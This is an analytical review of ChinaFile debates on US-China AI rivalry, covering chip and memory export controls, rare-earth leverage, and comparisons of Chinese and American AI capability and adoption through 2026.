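Three contributors attributed Washington's caution to rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. China has a near monopoly on these magnets. In 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs, Beijing halted shipments and began to require export licences. One contributor said that even a brief interruption threatened to force the American car industry to give in.

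Contributors disagreed about how much power this gave China. The one who complained of unrewarded concessions wrote that Beijing had convinced Washington that China had all the leverage, and that "that perception is false". The previous month, in ChinaFile's *How Much Has Trump Changed His Position on China?*, another contributor had argued that China did have the most important forms of leverage. That contributor wrote that American leverage came mainly from controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China could "struggle through on lesser chips", but some American factories might stop without certain magnets.

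Over a period of months, the August contributor has the stronger argument. A developer with worse chips can still train a model, only more slowly, whereas a carmaker cannot sell a car without its motor. Over many years the balance is less clear, because it depends on whether America can build magnet factories faster than China can replace American and allied chipmaking tools.

The August contributors were also uneasy about bargaining over chips. A former American trade official wrote that relaxing export controls broke with a decades-old bipartisan policy of not negotiating over national security. Trump had probably already broken with that policy over ZTE. Another contributor thought Trump had "abandoned AI containment" to get a deal, but that the shortage of federal money for basic research might matter more to the AI race.

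One contributor to *Chips and Soybeans* called the Biden-era controls "rushed, sloppy" and said that Washington had imposed a "massive number" of them without enough advice from industry, and that China's rare-earth licences were now forcing officials to reconsider. The comment gives no example of a bad rule. Nvidia's repeated chip redesigns suggest that officials misjudged where to set the limits, but this could support tighter controls as easily as fewer. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo criticised the breadth of the controls more fully, arguing that an effort to protect a few critical technologies had gradually spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries.

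### Why one contributor opposed selling memory

The contributor who corrected the record on Trump's concessions began their argument with the administration's own goal of keeping China dependent on American chips instead of "going all in on indigenization".

Selling Nvidia's chips to China was meant to make Chinese developers dependent on them, but they will stay dependent only while Huawei cannot make enough good AI chips of its own. Each of Huawei's chips needs high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, which would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. American controls restrict Huawei's supply of this memory, which limits how many AI chips it can finish. If Washington loosened those controls, Huawei could make more chips and sell them to Chinese companies that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which would undo their dependence.

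An Nvidia chip comes with its memory inside, so selling one increases China's computing power but not Huawei's production. Loosening the controls on memory would increase both. People who want to deny China computing power and people who want to keep it dependent on American products therefore both have reason to support the memory controls, even though they disagree about the H20.

The argument depends on memory being a bottleneck. Extra memory would not help Huawei much if its shortage of processors were worse. The controls would also lose their value once Chinese factories could make enough memory themselves. The contributor called memory only "one of the major constraints" on Huawei.

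The same contributor doubted that the plan to make China dependent would work anyway, because Beijing would not trust any deal enough to give up on self-reliance. China's instruction not to buy Nvidia chips might show that it would accept weaker AI for a while to build its own industry, or it might be a bid for much better American chips.

Trump then offered China better chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times as good as the best chip then available to China. Yet ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, describing the situation around the time of Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, said China was building up its own chip capacity and refusing "even approved Nvidia exports". This fits the first explanation much better, although Beijing could still have been holding out for a better chip than the H200.

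### Computing power, AI progress and leverage

The evidence on whether chip controls work differs depending on what people mean by "work", which may be limiting China's computing power, slowing its AI development, or giving Washington something to bargain with.

It is strongest on computing power. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing also said that China had no plans to match the H200 within two years, and ChinaTalk described Beijing in 2026 as short of computing power. Huawei could partly make up for weaker chips by building more of them, but the contributor who opposed selling memory noted that China's own chips were in limited supply. Nvidia's lead began before the controls, so they did not create the whole gap, but they stopped Chinese companies from closing it by legally buying Nvidia's best chips.

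Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls by an unknown amount. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas publicised a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Such cases cover only the smuggling that officials catch, so the total could be far larger.

Having less computing power does not necessarily slow Chinese AI proportionally, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. They also have a domestic supplier in Huawei. In August 2025, Fortune judged that Huawei's Ascend chips were behind Nvidia's best but compared well with those Nvidia was selling in China. The comparison favors Huawei because Nvidia had weakened its Chinese products to comply with American rules, and it was made before the decision to allow sales of the H200 to China.

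Chinese developers have also had alternatives to Huawei. FPRI found that Chinese organisations, some with military ties, were using foreign cloud services to get round the restrictions, and Chinese companies could legally buy each of Nvidia's redesigned chips until a new rule restricted it. Strong Chinese models are therefore poor evidence that computing power doesn't matter, since their developers may have had more of it than Washington intended.

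The controls have given Washington some leverage, but China has used its own at least as well. Soon after the October 2022 rule, Lawfare asked whether the United States was wasting future leverage by acting when it did. The research firm Rhodium Group saw Washington's reversal on the H20 chip partly as an admission that China's pressure through raw materials and antitrust investigations was working.

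The truce of autumn 2025 looks better for Washington. It suspended the Affiliates Rule, which was only about six weeks old. In return, China held back its newest rare-earth controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which effectively removed some restrictions dating from 2023, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Washington had won concessions by threatening to tighten controls. Offering to sell Nvidia chips is less useful while Beijing tells its companies to refuse them. Memory and chipmaking equipment are probably more valuable to China, but trading them away would help Huawei make the chips it is now short of.

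## How capable did contributors think Chinese AI was?

Few contributors thought China's best AI was ahead of America's. They disagreed about how far behind it was, partly because they used different measures. In 2018 they mostly compared data, money and researchers. Later contributors looked at how widely companies used AI, how much electricity China could supply, and how well Chinese models performed.

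### The argument from data

In July 2018, ChinaFile's *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?* asked whether Chinese companies would overtake Silicon Valley. ChatGPT was more than four years away, and the contributors mostly had in mind facial recognition, self-driving cars and similar uses of machine learning.

Andrew Batson thought China was already a global leader in AI, in the sense that most lists put it in the top two. At one major AI conference in 2017, 23 percent of the authors were from China and 34 percent from the United States. Many of the top Chinese researchers had studied at American universities or worked for American companies, particularly Microsoft. Batson therefore saw the two countries more as parts of one research field than as separate competitors.

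He also explained why many Chinese researchers expected to do well. A program learns to recognise faces by finding patterns in enormous numbers of examples. China had more smartphone users than any other country, and they produced more data, so the researchers expected its programs to be better eventually. Batson himself argued that this stage of AI suited China because a government plan can attract money to an industry, even though it can't tell people how to be creative. Most experts thought that the breakthroughs of 2014 and 2015 had come from more computing power and better-organised data, not from new concepts. He warned that AI might not continue to suit China so well.

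Virgilio Bisio was more confident about China's advantage in data. He cited the country's 800 million internet users and a forecast that this advantage would let China match or lead the United States in three of four coming "waves" of AI. One of the forecasters was Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese firm that invests in AI companies. Bisio also noted that Chinese firms received 48 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, compared with 38 percent for American firms.

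Elsa Kania asked whether China's data advantage would last or prove "ephemeral", and whether China could solve its problems with semiconductors. She thought China and the United States might both become AI superpowers. Jeff Cao agreed that China had plenty of data, supportive policies and loose internet regulation, but wrote that it "still lags far behind America" in chips, core algorithms and top researchers. He called the ZTE affair an obvious lesson.

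Lotus Ruan was more worried about how the data was used. Most of the government's domestic investment in big data in 2016 had gone to public security projects, and companies such as SenseTime were building products around the state's needs. Bisio described police in Shenzhen showing jaywalkers' faces on large screens. A country can lead in surveillance AI because its government buys a lot of it and few laws restrict it, so such a lead is little evidence of how capable the rest of its AI industry is.

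The data argument has held up poorly for language models. Baidu had decades of data from its search engine and other services, but its chatbot, Ernie Bot, flopped in 2023. DeepSeek, which changed many people's minds about Chinese AI in January 2025, was a small firm backed by a hedge fund. The investor James Wang later told ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the same".

Cao's list of weaknesses has held up better. In *Mandate of AI* (May 2026), Afra Wang described visiting almost every major Chinese AI lab and finding an "insatiable appetite" for Nvidia chips. One founder told Wang that the best people were still leaving the country. But China depends less on American training than Batson's examples might suggest. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a 2026 study of almost 14 million Chinese patents, found that fewer than one in ten of the patents in critical technologies involved an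 inventor with experience in the United States. That figure covers many fields besides AI, though, and Batson was writing only about leading researchers.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

On 7 June 2023 ChinaFile published *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, Johanna Costigan's interview with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding distinguished between innovation capacity, a country's ability to make breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. He thought people paid too much attention to innovation capacity.

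Suppose a Chinese lab invents the world's best software for spotting faulty parts, which cuts a factory's costs by 10 percent, and an American imitation cuts them by 8 percent. If 2 percent of Chinese factories install the original and 30 percent of American factories install the imitation, average costs fall by 0.2 percent in China and by 2.4 percent in the United States, twelve times as much, even though the Chinese software is better.

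Ding's historical example was the United States in the late nineteenth century. Its best students went to Germany, and other countries led in fields such as chemical engineering. But American companies were better at applying the new methods across many industries. Someone who ranked countries by their Nobel Prizes or research institutes would have missed how strong the American economy was becoming.

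He thought China now had the opposite problem. Government institutions did a lot of its research, and discoveries moved less easily from universities to companies than in the United States, where the law made it easier to turn university research into a start-up. Chinese AI papers were less likely than European and American ones to have authors from both a university and a company. Ding's essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* also cited regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

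By this standard, the conference authors and start-up funding that impressed contributors in 2018 were the wrong measures. Ding made the same criticism of an Australian think tank's finding that China led in 37 of 44 technologies, and he doubted that it was a good measure even of innovation. He worried that exaggerating China's strength would encourage reckless policies, as the illusory "missile gap" with the Soviet Union had during the Cold War.

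The distinction is useful, but Ding's evidence about China was fairly indirect. Joint papers show that universities and companies work together, but they don't show how many factories use the results, and he acknowledged that good figures on diffusion were hard to find. He still argued in a later book, as he explained to The Wire China, that the United States was better than China at spreading key technologies. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated*, an account of its 2026 conference, took nearly the opposite view. It blamed repeated surprises such as DeepSeek on a failure to understand how China builds technological capacity and "scales it with speed".

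### Waiting for another Sputnik

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to come close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. That June, ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* asked where the next shock might come from. Some contributors chose biotechnology or electric cars. Those who discussed AI wrote more about the industry behind the models than about the models themselves.

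One contributor thought the United States was still ahead in "frontier innovation", but China was working out how to industrialise AI by building its own chips, data centres and power supply. Small nuclear reactors could power data centres inland, away from the east coast's crowded grid. China had 30 reactors under construction, nearly half the world's total, while the United States had brought only three online since 1996. The contributor imagined an advanced model trained on Huawei chips in a nuclear-powered data centre.

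Another contributor thought the shock had already arrived with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of AI chips said to match or beat Nvidia's best product while using more energy. Each Huawei chip was weaker, but China had enough electricity to make up for that. If China announced a world-leading AI capability within 12 months, the contributor wrote, it would "almost certainly be because of CM384".

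That forecast was conditional, and a year later ChinaFile's editors still put American companies narrowly ahead. Huawei has made some progress with its chips. Afra Wang had read that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. But a company founder told Wang that the company had to buy Huawei chips and didn't use them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system was also a weaker example of self-reliance than it looked. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, called it a "common misconception" that China made the Huawei chip itself.

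A third contributor went further and called the new Shidaowan nuclear plant "much more important than DeepSeek", arguing that energy, not chip performance, limits AI. This is much less convincing for China, where labs have had plenty of electricity but too few good chips, than for American companies, where it may be true because they can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford.

The same contributor argued more convincingly that DeepSeek, unlike the Soviet space programme, had not been secret. It had published papers on its methods and let anyone download its models, but hardly anyone in the United States had been paying attention. The contributor called this an "attention failure" and expected Americans to be just as surprised by Chinese robotaxis and fully automated factories, which were already running in public view.

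Ding had feared that Americans would overreact to Chinese technology, while another contributor in 2025 thought they weren't reacting enough. Prominent Americans had declared Sputnik moments over high-speed rail in 2011, 5G in 2019, hypersonic missiles in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2025, and each declaration made the next less effective. Federal spending had never matched the alarm. The two complaints are compatible, because politicians can exaggerate a threat and still do little about it.

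### Who uses Chinese models?

In 2023 the China scholar Xu Chenggang predicted that censorship would keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level. Wenhao Ma's March 2026 ChinaFile feature, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, opens with such doubts and then gives evidence of how well Chinese models were doing.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The 20 most intelligent models, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis | 6 were Chinese |
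| The top 15 open models, according to the same company | 9 were Chinese |
| The top 20 open models on Design Arena, where people vote on design work | 17 were Chinese |
| The 10 most-used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in late 2025 | 3 were Chinese |
| The 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users | 22 were Chinese, 19 of them used mainly outside China |
| American businesses paying for DeepSeek, estimated by the finance company Ramp | 0.1 percent |

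China does best among open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so rankings of open models leave out many of the strongest American ones. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* reported that Chinese open models also passed American ones in share of worldwide downloads in 2025, 17.1 percent to 15.7 percent.

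The figures for American businesses' use of Chinese AI differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, said that 80 percent of the start-ups approaching the firm were using a Chinese open model. Ramp's figure of 0.1 percent counted subscriptions to DeepSeek, which leaves out companies that download an open model without paying its developer. Start-ups looking for investment are also unusually keen to try new software. Ramp's economist said that some businesses had experimented with DeepSeek before switching to cheap American models.

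Ma found that most users cared about performance and price. Customers ask a shop's chatbot "Where is my order?" far more often than they ask it about the Tiananmen crackdown. Running an open model outside China also keeps users' data from going there and avoids some of the censorship, which DeepSeek applies mainly in its own app and website.

Some of the censorship remains in the model. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions. It refused fewer than 2 percent of them outright, but in over 11 percent of cases its answer didn't match the question or its own reasoning. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, was more concerned about these answers than about the refusals, because users may not notice the mismatch. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* likewise found that developers building on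 Chinese models struggled to remove the official line.

Xu was therefore wrong about how good a censored model could be. Yaqiu Wang, who studies free expression at the University of Chicago, argued more cautiously that political censorship distorts what a model learns and could make it less reliable on other subjects. The rankings do not show a large effect of this kind, but most were not designed to detect one.

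### What does it mean to be ahead in 2026?

In their June 2026 introduction to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, ChinaFile's editors wrote that American companies had a "narrow lead" in the most advanced AI, citing Stanford University's AI Index. They thought Chinese companies were arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across the Global South.

Afra Wang thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models was growing. Chinese labs took many ideas from Silicon Valley, and had started focusing on coding after Anthropic, an American AI company, made it a priority. Anthropic had also built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, and Chinese researchers could not legally use it. Wang asked when anyone had last heard of someone both praising and using DeepSeek's V4.

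In *Mandate of AI*, Wang cited a rough estimate by the research group Epoch that the United States was about seven months ahead. AI has been improving so quickly that a model can look dated after seven months, so the lead may be larger than the editors' phrase "narrow lead" suggests. Public rankings may also make the gap look smaller than it is, because evaluators can't test models that American companies haven't released.

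The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. Wang relied partly on how little excitement V4 had caused, which can change quickly. By August, the Chinese news site Guancha was describing "one global shock after another" from Chinese models and near-panic in American political and technology circles (*The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026). On cybersecurity, though, another contributor reported that China's contractors admitted they had nothing comparable to Mythos.

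Wang found that people in Chinese labs hardly thought about a race with America, and almost none believed they were close to Silicon Valley's level. Cao was similarly modest in 2018. This modesty could affect policy if officials share it, because *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Beijing's balance between developing and controlling AI has shifted with China's view of its own technological position.

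Another contributor objected to describing AI as a single race, because facial recognition, drug discovery and chatbots are different technologies, and a company's small lead in one of them may not help its country. This contributor thought the two countries' competition was most real in military uses, which were still largely undeveloped, and considered claims about who would reach superhuman AI first to be speculation.

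One contributor thought the two governments might agree, despite their rivalry, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because neither wants terrorists to make biological weapons with AI's help. The contributor called the chance only "small but genuine", because the governments' only previous round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little. Another contributor thought "a governance race would be a good race to be in" and pointed out that Chinese scholars had drafted laws on questions that Western legislators had barely touched, such as how users can stop an AI agent that acts on their behalf.

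### Has China overtaken America in using AI?

If the editors were right about industrial use, Ding's 2023 judgement is out of date. The Chinese government's 2025 AI+ plan calls for AI throughout the economy, but a plan is poor evidence of what companies are doing. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI Takes Off* (2026) also warned of emerging overcapacity and continuing shortages of advanced chips.

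Wang's trip produced mixed evidence. A robot in Beijing was fetching medicines from pharmacy shelves. Almost every lab admitted it was scared of Doubao, the AI model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, because ByteDance could reach so many people with it. Doubao is a better example than Ernie Bot of how a large internet company can benefit from its users, even if their data doesn't produce a better model. But humanoid robots still had few practical uses, and when Wang looked for everyday AI products in Shenzhen, one store was selling gimmicks such as anime-style AI figurines and fluffy dolls billed as "AI education companions".

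Ding's argument depends on the share of companies using AI in each country, but no contributor gave that figure for both. The most telling example in the June 2026 Conversation was a Hangzhou court case. A company had decided that AI could do much of a quality-control supervisor's work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. So at least some Chinese employers are using AI seriously enough to try replacing staff with it, but such rulings will make that more expensive.
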